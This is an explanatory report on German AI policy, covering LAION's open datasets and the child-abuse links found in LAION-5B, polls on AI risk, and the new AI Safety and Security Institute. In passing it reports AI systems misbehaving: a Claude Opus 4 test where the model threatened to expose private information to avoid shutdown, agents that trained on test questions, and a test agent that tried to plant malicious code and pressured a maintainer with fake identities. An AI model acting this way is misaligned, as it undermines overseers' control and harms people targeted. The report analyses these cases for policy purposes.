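Matching each measure to the harm it is meant to prevent probably makes more sense. Tests for help with biological weapons or for loss of control can wait until a model is capable enough that the result is uncertain, provided someone regularly checks its capabilities. Developers should already protect against abuse images, hidden instructions and invented facts, and do so more strictly for models that people can download, because they can't repair those copies later. On this view, Black Forest Labs needs safeguards against abuse images at least as good as Google's and hardly any tests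 for biological weapons, while Aleph Alpha should test Kolibri thoroughly for hidden instructions before a ministry connects the model to its files.

The merger could soon bring Aleph Alpha under the stricter rules. Besides the Schwarz Group's €500 million, a consortium backed by the Canadian government could invest another $3 billion, according to press reports that Deutscher cites. With that much money, the combined company could train a model above the threshold. It would then have to do the evaluations that Aleph Alpha saw no need to commit to in 2025.

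## LAION and the case for open-source AI

LAION (Large-scale Artificial Intelligence Open Network) is a non-profit association of volunteers in Hamburg that releases datasets and models for free. Stable Diffusion, the image generator that the Black Forest Labs team had worked on, was trained on images that LAION had catalogued. LAION's members argue that AI is safer when outsiders can examine it.

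People use "open-source AI" loosely. Aleph Alpha, for example, publishes Kolibri's weights (its parameters). LAION also wants developers to publish their training data and code. The data mostly helps people inspect a model, while the weights also let them use it however they like.

### A volunteer project with a supercomputer

Christoph Schuhmann, a schoolteacher of physics and computer science, runs LAION from the outskirts of Hamburg. The Japan Times (2023) reported that the only sign of LAION at his house was its name in pencil on the mailbox. He and two co-founders had met on a chat server for AI enthusiasts. After OpenAI presented its image generator DALL·E in January 2021, they decided to build the kind of dataset that only large companies had. Volunteers assembled LAION's largest dataset for roughly $10,000, according to *LAION Roars*.

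Falling Walls' *LAION* (2023) names Schuhmann, Richard Vencu, Romain Beaumont, Robert Kaczmarczyk and Jenia Jitsev as LAION's five founding members. Jitsev leads a machine-learning lab at the Jülich Supercomputing Centre. Helmholtz's *Artificial intelligence for all* (2023) also lists his Jülich colleague Mehdi Cherti as a co-founder.

The project was cheap partly because others provided much of what it needed. Volunteers processed pictures on their own computers, and the Gauss Centre for Supercomputing gave LAION time on Jülich's JUWELS Booster. Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets, and Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, contributed money and storage. Stability AI also needed the data for its own use.

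### How LAION built LAION-5B

LAION-5B is a list of 5.85 billion links to pictures, each with a caption. It doesn't contain the pictures themselves. Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022), in *LAION-5B*, describe how they made it:

1. They took web pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and picked out images with alt-text, the description that screen readers read aloud to blind users.
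2. Software sorted the captions into English, other languages and no clear language.
3. About 300 small rented computers downloaded the pictures. Each needed 10 to 15 minutes for 10,000 links, so 50 billion pictures would take four to six months.
4. They discarded captions of fewer than five characters, very small files, duplicates and files that might be malicious.
5. CLIP, a model that OpenAI had published, scored how well each picture matched its caption, and they dropped the pairs with low scores.
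6. Other classifiers estimated how likely each remaining picture was to be pornographic or to have a watermark.

CLIP turns a picture into a list of numbers, p, and a caption into another list, c. The score is the cosine similarity of the two lists:

similarity = (p · c) / (|p| × |c|)

The product p · c is the sum of the products of the numbers in matching positions. The length |p| is the square root of the sum of the squares of p's numbers. Suppose the picture's numbers are (1, 2, 2) and the caption's are (2, −1, 2), though real lists are much longer. Both lists have length 3, and p · c is 2 − 2 + 4 = 4, so the similarity is 4/9, or 0.44. A caption with the numbers (2, 1, −2) would score 0.

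A picture and its caption stayed in the dataset if the pair scored at least 0.28 for an English caption or 0.26 for a caption in any other language. This filter removed about 90 percent of the 50 billion pictures. It tested only whether the picture and the caption matched, so an accurately described illegal picture would pass.

Schuhmann and colleagues also used CLIP to filter out illegal content, but they warned that such filters are far from perfect. They kept legal but offensive pictures and tagged them so that researchers could study or exclude them. Their classifier marked 3 percent of the dataset, or about 175 million pictures, as unsafe. They strongly recommended using the dataset only for academic research. Such a recommendation has little force once anyone can download the data, and the Stable Diffusion project used parts of it for a public image generator.

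The dataset served LAION's research aim by letting the team train its own versions of CLIP, whose training data OpenAI had kept private, on JUWELS Booster. The largest version trained on 400 million of LAION's pairs recognised 72.8 percent of the pictures in a standard test, compared with 75.6 percent for OpenAI's. With about 2 billion pairs, it reached 75.2 percent.

### The petition and the letters

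In March 2023, the same month that the Future of Life Institute called for a pause, LAION asked governments to keep up the pace of AI research. *Petition for Keeping Up the Progress Tempo on AI Research* (Schuhmann, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) called on the EU, the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and others to build a public computing centre modelled on CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. The centre would have at least 100,000 AI chips, which would give it about four times the capacity of the Jupiter supercomputer in Jülich if each chip were as fast as an H100. Researchers there would develop open models as capable as GPT-4.

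The petition's main argument against slowing down was that companies and states would continue developing AI in secret while public researchers lost the chance to check their work. Schuhmann told Sifted that legislating to slow AI down was "a lost battle". But companies could still work in secret if a public computing centre were built. The centre would give researchers a powerful model to study, which would help them check companies' models only if those models had similar faults. The Tübingen finding that models increasingly make the same mistakes suggests that they often do.

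LAION also wanted safety laboratories at the centre, with security levels like those in biological research. This fits awkwardly with the plan's open-source aims, because high-security laboratories don't release the dangerous material they study. The petition didn't specify who would decide whether a model was too dangerous to publish. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, later proposed a European "CERN for AI" with openness "where responsible" and security "where necessary". Its *Building CERN for AI* puts the cost at €30–35 billion over the first three years. LAION's petition collected 3,627 signatures, and openPetition's *Securing Our Digital Future* (2023) lists it as unsuccessful.

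LAION then turned to the AI Act. In LAION's *An Open Letter to the European Parliament*, dated 28 April 2023, it made three requests:

- Open-source researchers should be able to comply with the Act, and where appropriate the EU should exempt open models from rules meant for services like ChatGPT.
- Rules for foundation models should be proportional to their actual risk.
- The EU should build public supercomputers, where researchers could test the riskiest systems under strict security.

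The letter's prominent German supporters included the KI Bundesverband, Antonio Krüger of DFKI, Bernhard Schölkopf in Tübingen and Kristian Kersting in Darmstadt. Krüger and Schölkopf later advised on the International AI Safety Report, so at least some Germans who worry about AI's risks also want open models. In July, LAION, GitHub, Hugging Face and others made further suggestions in Creative Commons' *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act* (2023).

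In September 2023, LAION's *Towards a Transparent AI Future* called open source the "gold standard" for AI security and argued that the EU should regulate applications rather than the underlying technology. Germany, France and Italy made the same argument two months later. The final AI Act exempts open-source models from some documentation duties, unless they pose a systemic risk.

### Inspection and recall

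LAION argues that open systems are safer because many people can inspect them and fix the flaws they find. Its example is Linux, an operating system whose code anyone can read and improve.

Inspection has worked for some AI models. Abdelnabi and Salem needed a model's weights to change its awareness of being tested, and researchers looking for memorised pictures in Stable Diffusion needed to know its training data. LAION also improved the tagging for LAION-5B after outside researchers found pornography and misogynistic content in its earlier dataset of 400 million pairs.

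Open models are harder to repair than Linux. A programmer who finds a mistake in Linux can usually see which lines to change, but nobody can find a fault by reading billions of weights. The owner of a Linux server also normally wants a security update because the flaw puts the server at risk, while someone who uses an image generator to humiliate a classmate wants to keep the flaw. If 100,000 people have a model and 99 percent install a repaired version, 1,000 old copies remain, including those kept by people who misuse the model. Users have downloaded open models by Jitsev and his team at LAION more than 100 million times, according to Helmholtz's *Jenia Jitsev*, so a recall would be hopeless.

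A model that nobody can recall is only a nuisance if it translates badly, but would be a permanent danger if it helped people make weapons. Even Open Future's *Concerns Over the Impact of the AI Act on Open-Source R&D*, which was sympathetic to LAION's letter, warned against loopholes for malicious users.

One compromise is to give the weights and data to outside researchers first and publish them only if the tests go well. This would preserve much of the benefit of inspection, but the developer would probably choose the researchers, and LAION wants people to be able to check a model without a company's permission.

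### Links to illegal images

In December 2023, LAION-5B became a test of both arguments. *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) reported that the dataset linked to hundreds of images known to be child sexual abuse material (CSAM). David Thiel was the chief technologist of the Stanford Internet Observatory, which studies online abuse.

According to a report in the AI Incident Database, he concentrated on links that LAION's own classifier had marked as unsafe. He used a service called PhotoDNA to compare the pictures' digital fingerprints with those of known abuse images, and he also searched for similar pictures. The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023) reports that the observatory examined more than 32 million entries. Courthouse News' *AI text-to-image generators being trained on images of child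 sexual abuse* reports that the observatory found 3,226 suspected images, of which outside organisations confirmed at least 1,008.

The suspected images made up about one in 1.8 million entries. The true number is probably higher, because Thiel examined only about half a percent of the dataset and fingerprints match only images that the authorities already know about.

LAION took its datasets offline, citing a "zero tolerance policy for illegal content" (Fortune, 2023). 404 Media found public chats in which LAION's leaders had discussed the possibility of such content much earlier. Hendrix (2023) pointed out in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data* that earlier research had also criticised the "dubious curation" of large datasets.

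Thiel could check LAION-5B because it was public. Companies that also collect pictures from the web but keep their datasets secret may have the same problem, and outsiders can't find out. This is a strong point in LAION's favour, but the check came about two years after LAION had collected the links, and having many users did little to speed it up. Few organisations can lawfully examine such images or have the fingerprints to identify them. LAION could have asked one of these organisations to check the links before publication.

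Repairing the dataset took until the summer of 2024, when LAION released a cleaned version called Re-LAION-5B. LAION had removed thousands of links, according to 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being ‘Cleaned’ of Child Sexual Abuse* (2024). The new version helps people who train models from now on, but it doesn't change old copies of the dataset or models already trained on them.

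Thiel's report called for an end to the distribution of models based on an early version of Stable Diffusion, according to The Decoder's *Researchers find child abuse images in training data for AI image generators*. Almost a year later, the child-protection organisation Thorn found that offenders still used such models more than any others, in a case study for Partnership on AI (2024). This finding gives critics of open weights strong evidence that developers can't withdraw a model once they have released it.

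A study led by Ana-Maria Cretu of CISPA found that even removing all pictures of children from training data gives only limited protection against models generating child sexual abuse material (CISPA, *Dataset Filtering Provides Only Limited Protection Against CSAM Generation in Text-to-Image Models*, 2026). Developers therefore need other safeguards as well.

### The Hamburg copyright case

Publishing the dataset also exposed LAION to a lawsuit from a photographer whose picture it had downloaded in 2021. The picture was a preview from a stock-photo agency whose website prohibited access by automated programs. LAION had copied the picture only to compare it with its caption, but the photographer wants a court to forbid the copying.

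The regional court in Hamburg dismissed his claim in September 2024, and Hanseatisches Oberlandesgericht's *KI und Urheberrecht* (2025) announced on 10 December 2025 that the higher regional court had rejected his appeal. The higher court relied on two exceptions in German copyright law, which CEPIC's *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026) describes in English.

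One exception allows people to copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining, which is automated analysis to extract information. Copyright owners can opt out, but for works online they must do so in machine-readable form. The agency had written its opt-out as an ordinary sentence, and the photographer hadn't shown that machines could read it in 2021. A language model can easily read such a sentence today, so a court might decide differently about a more recent download.

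The other exception covers non-commercial research organisations and has no such opt-out. The court accepted that LAION was such an organisation even though companies also use its data. A company that built the same dataset for profit couldn't rely on this exception.

The Federal Court of Justice heard the photographer's further appeal on 3 September 2026. His lawyer argued that LAION had compared only one picture with one caption at a time, while data mining requires large amounts of data. LAION's lawyer called the comparison a textbook example of data mining, according to Unternehmen-Heute's *Datensatz für KI-Training*. The photographer's argument seems a little strained, since LAION made this comparison billions of times.

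The presiding judge, Thomas Koch, confirmed that the download was a copy but left open whether an exception applied. A few days later, Preiss (2026) reported in *Laion case could steer EU AI copyright reform* that the judges were "poised" to refer the case to the EU's top court. The decision is due on 17 December 2026, according to Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026), so the Hamburg judgment of December 2025 is still the latest ruling.

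An opinion in another case may help LAION. A Hungarian publisher is suing Google over the Gemini chatbot's use of its articles. On 3 November, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, an adviser to the EU court, argued that the data-mining exception generally covers training language models, provided that developers have lawful access to the works, which rules out pirate sites (Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*). The judges aren't bound by such opinions but often follow them, as KIberblick's *EuGH-Gutachten* (2026) points out.

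The case could affect safety research as well as photographers. Proving that a picture is in a public dataset is much easier than proving that it is in a secret one. If LAION loses, developers will have another reason to keep their training data secret, and outsiders could not repeat Thiel's check on secret data.

### LAION in 2025 and 2026

LAION still says its members work to keep large-scale AI research open, but its recent output is mostly technical. It has launched a website where listeners compare how well artificial voices act. LAION's *News & releases* also lists LAION-BVD, a dataset produced jointly with researchers including Schölkopf and Matthias Bethge of Tübingen.

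Other organisations now make much the same policy case that LAION made in 2023. Mozilla's *Harnessing open source AI to advance digital sovereignty* (2025), an open letter to European governments, argues that open-source AI allows independent audits and that these are essential for safety. *Europe and Open Source AI* (2026) treats the claim that secrecy is safer as an old argument that has come back. On this account, Europe only has to decide how to support open-source AI, not whether to support it. That seems premature for the most capable models, because the weights can't be recalled if an audit finds a problem after release.

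LAION's work on emotions raises a smaller version of the same problem. LAION and Intel built EmoNet, a set of open tools for AI that recognises how people feel. These tools could make a voice assistant more considerate, but the AI Act bans emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. LAION can't stop an employer from downloading the tools and using them on staff, so the authorities have to enforce the ban.

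## What Germans think about AI risk, and how the media present it

LAION's petition and the authors' petition on the AI Act each attracted only a few thousand signatures. Very few Germans take part in such campaigns, but pollsters have asked the public about AI fairly often since the start of 2025. Many of people's worries are about everyday matters such as false information and the safety of their data. Germans also trust their government to regulate AI more than people in most other EU countries trust theirs, though what they say they want it to do depends a good deal on who asks and how.

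### How worried Germans are

The most useful international comparison comes from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation funded mainly by The Pew Charitable Trusts. Pew surveyed 28,333 adults in 24 countries between January and April 2025 and questioned Americans separately (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, *How People Around the World View AI*, 2025). It reached Germans by phone. Pew asked how "the increased use of artificial intelligence in daily life" made people feel, and how much they trusted various governments "to regulate the use of artificial intelligence effectively". The table gives percentages from Pew's *Topline questionnaire* (2025). The last two columns combine "a lot of trust" and "some trust".

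| | More concerned | Equally concerned and excited | More excited | Trust own country | Trust the EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 29 | 53 | 17 | 70 | 71 |
| Netherlands | 34 | 48 | 16 | 68 | 68 |
| France | 35 | 49 | 15 | 47 | 47 |
| Britain | 39 | 46 | 13 | 57 | 56 |
| Italy | 50 | 37 | 12 | 37 | 42 |
| United States | 50 | 38 | 10 | 44 | 43 |
| South Korea | 16 | 61 | 22 | 55 | 53 |

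Germans were clearly less worried than Americans or Italians. But more than half of the Germans chose the middle answer, which can mean either ambivalence or no strong opinion.

Germans seem to have become less enthusiastic about AI since then. In July 2026 the market research company Ipsos (2026) published German results from its study of 32 countries. In a year, the share of Germans who were excited about products and services that use AI had fallen from 45 to 37 percent, and the share who thought such products had more advantages than disadvantages had fallen from 49 to 37 percent.

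Bitkom paid for a phone survey of 1,003 people aged 16 and over in February and March 2026. It asked whether they saw AI more as an opportunity or more as a danger. According to Bitkom's *Künstliche Intelligenz in Deutschland* (2026), 69 percent chose opportunity, five points fewer than a year earlier, and 27 percent chose danger. Forty-two percent of all respondents, and 32 percent of those who use AI, said they would rather live in a world without it. Since 69 and 42 add up to more than 100, some people who called AI an opportunity must also have preferred a world without it.

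A poll for the public broadcaster ARD a few weeks later had gloomier results. The Star's *Survey shows Germans divided over AI's impact on future* (2026) reports that 38 percent of respondents expected AI to improve their lives over the next five years, while 45 percent expected it to make life worse. Opinion probably didn't change that much within weeks, since the same person can easily see AI as an opportunity for German industry and a nuisance in their own life.

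### Jobs, false information and extinction

Bitkom also asked people which worries they had about AI and let them choose several from a list. Half chose false information that is hard to recognise, and half chose too few rules and controls. Forty-nine percent worried that AI would get too much power, and 43 percent that their personal data wasn't safe. Only 18 percent worried that AI discriminates against people, although discrimination is one of the main reasons groups like AlgorithmWatch work on AI. In the ARD poll, people named deepfakes and similar images and videos as the greatest risk.

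More people expect AI to destroy jobs overall than worry about losing their own. In August 2025 the polling company YouGov surveyed nine countries, including Germany, the United States and Britain. In each country, 45 to 66 percent expected AI to destroy more jobs than it creates, but only 16 to 27 percent of people in work worried about their own current job, according to YouGov's *English-speaking Western countries more negative about AI than Western Europeans*. The same month, for the news agency dpa, YouGov asked 2,175 eligible voters in Germany about losing their jobs to AI. MIA's *Third of German residents fear losing job to AI, dpa survey reveals* (2025) reports that 34 percent were worried and 62 percent were not. The two surveys may have counted different groups of people, so the higher figure doesn't necessarily mean that Germans worry more than people in the other countries.

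Extinction comes up much less often. YouGov's nine-country survey, which included 2,316 people in Germany (YouGov, 2025), asked people to pick up to three likely causes of human extinction from a list. In each country, 9 to 16 percent picked robots or AI, while 53 to 65 percent picked nuclear war. In the YouGov paper *Public adoption, sentiment, feelings and regulatory demands on AI*, English, Posthofen and colleagues put the average for AI at 13 percent, one point behind the death of the bees, and conclude that people seem unlikely to consider AI an existential threat.

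The question can't really support that conclusion, because respondents had to rank dangers, not say how likely each one is. Suppose a woman in Leipzig thinks nuclear war has a 20 percent chance of ending humanity, climate change 15 percent, a pandemic 12 percent and AI 10 percent. She is extremely worried about AI, but it comes fourth, so it isn't among her three choices. Someone who thinks all these dangers are negligible might still pick AI as their third.

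Many more people express concern when asked about AI directly. When YouGov asked Americans in 2023 how concerned they were that AI could end the human race, 46 percent were very or somewhat concerned. In the 2025 survey, no more than 16 percent of Americans chose AI from the list. Some of that drop could be a real change in opinion over two years, but most of it probably comes from the different way the question was asked.

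Other German surveys come closer to measuring fear of losing control of AI, but they don't quite do so. The 49 percent in Bitkom's survey who fear that AI will get too much power could be thinking of a system that escapes its operators, or of an employer who lets software decide on promotions. Researchers at TU Darmstadt surveyed more than 2,000 people in Germany with YouGov and found that 40 percent thought superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, was likely, though people can expect superintelligence without fearing it. TNW's *TU Darmstadt found the people who know AI best fear it most* adds that invented answers and data protection worried people far more.

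### Trust in government and support for rules

Of the nine EU countries that Pew surveyed, Germany had the highest share of people who trusted their own country to regulate AI and the highest share who trusted the EU to do so. But 56 percent of Germans had little or no trust in the United States to regulate AI, and 65 percent had little or none in China.

This trust can't be based on past performance, because Germany had not yet decided who would supervise the AI Act when Pew asked. Many people also don't know the rules. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, including over 1,000 in Germany, starting in November 2024. It was a University of Melbourne study with KPMG, which advises companies on AI and so has a commercial interest in the subject. According to Euro Security's *Used but not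 trusted*, 91 percent of the Germans surveyed said they knew of no specific legal requirements for AI in Germany, although the AI Act was already law. Poushter and colleagues found that people who like an institution in general also tend to trust it with AI, which is probably the main reason for the trust Pew measured.

Germans are less trusting of the technology itself. Inside Telecom's *EU hates to say that zero trust AI is here* reports that 32 percent of Germans in the Melbourne study had confidence in what AI tools produce. Across all 47 countries, 46 percent were willing to trust AI systems, according to The New Times' *Global study reveals trust of AI remains critical challenge*. Germans were also less likely to have taken a course on AI (20 percent, compared with 39 percent worldwide), according to KPMG's *Between everyday life and concern* (2025).

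Specific rules are popular when a survey asks about them one at a time:

- Three quarters of Germans told Ipsos (2026) that products and services should have to disclose their use of AI.
- In the Melbourne study, 75 percent wanted internationally agreed standards.
- English and colleagues report that 64 percent wanted the EU to enforce its rules on big technology companies even if this angered Donald Trump, while 11 percent preferred a softer approach.
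- Three in five rejected the use of AI to control autonomous weapons, according to acatech's *Germans support new technologies and discover the benefits of AI*.

The AI Act already requires some disclosure but doesn't cover the weapons. The last result also fits a broader pattern. In 2026, the polling company forsa surveyed 2,009 people online for acatech, the German academy of engineering (acatech's *What Germans think about technology* (2026) describes the method). Respondents accepted AI as a tool but not as a decision-maker, according to acatech's *TechnikRadar 2026* (2026).

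### Two majorities for opposite policies

In spring 2025, Bitkom paid for a phone survey of 1,005 people. According to Bitkom's *KI-Nutzung boomt* (2025), 56 percent wanted the new government to loosen AI regulation to make Germany more competitive.

In late September, YouGov asked 1,001 German adults which mattered more: that governments have "effective regulations" for AI, even at the cost of slower progress, or that new technology such as AI can be "developed freely", even with less regulation. According to YouGov's *European Political Monthly Survey Results* (2025), 59 percent chose regulation, 19 percent chose free development and 22 percent didn't know. YouGov ran the survey on its own account, partly to promote a new product.

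One survey found a majority for looser rules, and the other found a majority for putting rules before speed. Unless many people changed their minds over the summer, at least 15 percent of Germans would have agreed with both. Bitkom's result mentions a benefit of loosening the rules but no drawback, while YouGov attached a drawback to each side and made people choose which they minded less. The two answers aren't strictly contradictory, because someone can want less paperwork and still want effective rules. But a minister who saw only one of these surveys would get a badly distorted idea of what voters want.

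YouGov's question is the fairer of the two, although "effective regulations" sounds better than "less regulated". YouGov used the same wording in other countries, so the results can be compared. Support for regulation was 78 percent in Britain, 73 percent in Spain and 71 percent in the United States. Germany's 59 percent was among the lowest results, just above Romania's 55 percent.

Wording matters most when people have no firm opinion, and many people in Germany have none about AI. Social Europe's *Europeans are more pragmatic about AI than their prophets* reports on a nine-country survey in which between 41 and 45 percent of people in Germany, France, Poland, Italy and Hungary were neutral or undecided about AI's merits. Respondents may also understand the term differently. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI* notes that AI is a varied and shifting concept, so one person may be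 thinking of a translation app and another of a killer robot.

### How the media present the risks

YouGov's *European Political Monthly* says the media often take a negative tone on AI, "not least with stories about AI bringing about the end of human civilisation". This is weak evidence about German newspapers and broadcasters, because it is a pollster's impression in an article about seven countries and no count of news stories supports it.

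A proper count would also need careful interpretation. Suppose researchers collect 2,000 German articles on AI and find that 300 discuss some risk, of which 60 mention loss of control or extinction. Catastrophic risk then appears in 3 percent of all the articles but in 20 percent of those that discuss risk. A critic could cite the 20 percent to argue that the media are alarmist, or the 3 percent to argue that they are complacent. The researchers would also have to decide how to classify articles that mention extinction only to dismiss it, and whether to count the head of an AI company as an expert or as an interested party.

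Reports about surveys are easier to check because readers can compare the headline with the numbers. TNW headlined its article on the Darmstadt study with the claim that the people who know AI best "fear it most". The article supports this with the finding that about 43 percent of people with very strong knowledge of AI expect it to take their jobs. That is a serious worry, but someone who read only the headline might well imagine a more apocalyptic fear.

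A sponsor's choices can also make Germans seem too positive about AI. In April 2026, Bitkom's president presented a slide whose heading said that only very few people reject AI on principle. The heading was based on the 13 percent of non-users who gave this as a reason for not using AI. The slides left out the 42 percent of all respondents who would rather live without AI. Bitkom published that figure in the full report in June, presumably after journalists had written their articles.

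Some campaigners doubt that frightening stories help them. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that messages about extinction have not produced lasting public engagement because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and don't see how the danger relates to their own lives. Two of the four authors work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants more public pressure on AI, so they have a practical reason to find out what works. SAIGE's plan to talk to German engineers about reliability first and extreme risks later follows similar logic.

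### What ITAS found in the arguments about extinction

The Institute for Technology Assessment and Systems Analysis (ITAS) in Karlsruhe has studied the arguments behind such stories. From 2024 to 2025, Reinhard Heil led a project there, funded by the federal research ministry, on whether AI could escape human control and threaten humanity. The team included Jascha Bareis, who had campaigned in 2023 against weakening the AI Act. ITAS's *Uncontrollable artificial intelligence* describes a literature review, interviews with experts about the German context, and a Delphi survey, in which experts typically answer questions, see a summary of everyone's answers and answer again.

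The review *AI going rogue?*, published in the journal *AI and Ethics* in 2026, looks for unstated assumptions among writers on existential risk. Human-IST (2026), an institute at the University of Fribourg in Switzerland, summarises what is apparently the same paper. According to the summary, a significant share of these writers favour alarmist stories that treat AI as if it were human. They rely on a functionalist theory of mind, the view that having a mind depends on how a system works and not on what it is made of, and some attribute consciousness to computers. Many also move from today's AI to artificial general intelligence without saying much about the shift, and they calculate probabilities as though one could compute the future. AlgorithmWatch similarly criticises such calculations.

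These are useful criticisms of how people argue. If a writer says an AI system will resist being switched off because it wants to live, the argument depends on the system having something like a human mind, and readers should know that. The move from current systems to general intelligence matters too, because evidence about a chatbot doesn't automatically apply to a much more capable system that nobody has built.

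But a claim can be true even if it is presented theatrically. To show that the danger is small, one would have to address the best version of the argument, which doesn't require AI to be conscious. A system that pursues a goal might avoid being switched off because it couldn't reach the goal afterwards. The agents in the Tübingen experiments that trained on the test questions broke the rules whether or not they were conscious. The participants in the Bielefeld workshop also agreed on this point.

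The other two criticisms also have limits. General intelligence may have been a remote speculation when some of the older literature appeared, but even Bitkom now wants Germany to prepare for it. The objection to made-up probabilities has the same weakness here as when AlgorithmWatch raises it, because governments still have to guess how likely the risks are. Reassuring claims deserve as much caution as alarming ones, even when they are made calmly.

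### Opinion, coverage and policy

German policy sometimes matches majority opinion, but this doesn't show that opinion caused the policy. In 2026, three quarters of Germans wanted AI products to be identified as AI, and some disclosure duties took effect that August. However, the European Commission had already proposed labels for chatbots in its 2021 draft of the AI Act.

Although 59 percent had told YouGov a few weeks earlier that regulation mattered more than speed, the German government joined France in asking to delay the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses. Ministers could have cited Bitkom's 56 percent in support, and industry's complaints about missing standards gave them another reason.

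Lobbyists clearly think that public opinion matters, because they pay to measure it. Two industry associations each found a majority for the policy that would suit their members. Bitkom published its 2025 survey together with demands for at least €10 billion in public money for AI over five years and more freedom for companies. Before the EU adopted the AI Act, TÜV-Verband, the association of technical inspection companies, announced that 83 percent of Germans were in favour of regulating AI and called for the Act's swift adoption (*Große Mehrheit fordert gesetzliche Vorgaben für sichere KI*). In its lobbying on the omnibus, it explicitly represents the view of independent testing bodies (*Evaluierung des EU-Vorschlags COM(2025) 836 (Digital Omnibus on AI)*, 2026).

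The ITAS project may be a small example of media coverage having an effect. In their project description, the researchers cite warnings about existential risk, in the media and from people in the AI field, as one reason to study the subject. The ministry funded the work, but it may have had other reasons for doing so.

University of Exeter researchers who studied a survey of 1,057 German adults observed that political parties weren't yet taking clear positions on generative AI (University of Exeter's *Research shows social divides in how Germans use and perceive Generative AI*). The researchers expect this to change as AI affects more of people's lives. In a June 2026 survey of 15 countries, including Germany, just over a third of respondents ranked AI among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration (GZERO Media, 2026).

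Parties may also have little to gain from a fight over regulation. In YouGov's survey, most voters of each of the four parties listed wanted to put rules first, from 52 percent of AfD voters to 76 percent of Green voters. The Green figure comes from only about 100 people, so it could easily be ten points off, but no more than 24 percent of any of the four groups preferred free development.

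## Germany's AI Safety and Security Institute and the authorities around it

The federal government set up the AI Safety and Security Institute (DE-AISI) in 2026 to find out what advanced AI models can do and to advise the government. Most Germans trust their country to regulate AI, but the institute has no regulatory powers. The power to act on its findings lies with other authorities in Germany and Brussels.

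### From Seoul to Mythos

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Germany endorsed a statement of intent to support AI safety institutes and connect them in a network. Britain had founded its own institute the year before. Germany took more than two years to follow, as Pralle, Frei and colleagues (2026) note in *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute*, an analysis for the think tank Institute for Law & AI.

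In July 2025 the federal government didn't seem to be in a hurry to found an institute. Answering questions from AfD members of the Bundestag, it said that the Seoul network also included research programmes and supervisory authorities (Bundesregierung 2025), which implied that Germany could take part without founding one.

The same answer suggests why an institute might be useful. The AfD members had asked about tests in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal a fictional employee's private information to avoid a shutdown. They cited a press report that the model had acted to protect itself in 84 percent of the scenarios. The government replied that it had no further information about the tests and that it learned about such models from various sources, including the International AI Safety Report. That report summarises research well, but the government would still need people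 who can examine a new model themselves.

The government's attitude changed with Claude Mythos. In 2026 Anthropic delayed the release of this new model, warning that it could find security holes in operating systems. According to Newswav's *Germany to set up national AI safety institute*, the German government didn't get access at first. Britain's AI Security Institute did, and CERTAIN says it was the only government body outside the United States involved in the release. Public debate in Germany was largely about whether attackers could use Mythos against the financial system.

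The KI Bundesverband issued a warning on 7 May in its letter *Europäische KI-Cybersouveränität* (Rothe, Abbou et al., 2026). The letter cited a British test in which Mythos had to attack a simulated company network in 32 steps, from scouting it out to taking it over completely. Mythos was the first model to complete all the steps, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

Ten attempts are too few for a precise estimate, and the true success rate could be anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent. But an attacker only has to succeed once, and if each attempt has a 30 percent chance and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in five is 83 percent. A real company might notice the first failures and lock the attacker out, so the danger to a well-guarded network is probably smaller.

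On 8 June, a month after the letter, the National Security Council decided to set up the institute. KIRA had called for one in March 2025, and researchers at DFKI and elsewhere already had a detailed concept. Mythos therefore probably explains the timing of the decision more than the idea itself. The council seems to have been thinking mainly of cyberattacks. Die Zeit's *Bundesregierung gründet Sicherheitsinstitut für künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) reports that the institute is also supposed to check whether the law is adequate for a crisis.

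dpa-AFX's *Deutsches KI-Sicherheitsinstitut geht in Berlin an den Start* (2026) reported on 31 August that DE-AISI had quietly begun work, without a photo call. A spokesperson for the digital ministry had said earlier that month that the core of the institute was already running and was in contact with its British and French counterparts and the EU's AI Office.

### Two authorities under one name

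For now DE-AISI is a virtual institute that relies on the existing capabilities of two authorities, the BSI for security and the Bundesnetzagentur for safety. The digital and interior ministries set it up jointly, according to why.berlin's *Berlin Gets Germany's New AI Safety Institute* (2026).

The BSI is an obvious choice because it has worked on AI for years, and it holds a yearly workshop on auditing AI systems with the technical inspection association TÜV and a Fraunhofer institute. The Bundesnetzagentur, the partner assigned to loss of control, is a more surprising choice because it has much less experience of AI. It regulates electricity, gas, telecommunications, post and railways, and it took on its main powers under the AI Act only in July 2026.

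An incident in Britain in July 2026 shows how hard it is to separate safety from security. *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (Wählisch, 2026) describes how AI agents that the British institute was testing took unauthorised actions on the live internet. One agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and used several invented identities to press a volunteer maintainer to approve it. The institute had deliberately given the agent internet access and wasn't actively monitoring it.

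The maintainer was the target of a cyberattack, which in Germany would be a matter for the BSI. The testers hadn't authorised the attack, so it was also unintended behaviour, which would be a matter for the Bundesnetzagentur. If each authority tests only for its own kind of problem, either could miss a case like this. The British institute discovered the behaviour itself, disclosed it and began changing its procedures. DE-AISI could avoid the same mistake by cutting test agents off from the internet unless someone is watching, and by having outsiders investigate anything that goes wrong.

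The government plans to expand the institute's range of subjects and its capacity in a second phase. It also wants DE-AISI to assess the opportunities that advanced models offer and to pass on findings relevant to security to companies and civil society. On 27 October, however, Bundestag's *Schrittweiser Ausbau des KI-Sicherheitsinstituts AISI* (2026) reported that the government had no concrete plans for the institute's long-term organisation, staff or funding. The same day, Hesse (2026), in *Bundesregierung*, reported a figure of €250 million for safe AI. This sum is unlikely to be the institute's budget, since the government had no financial plan for the institute.

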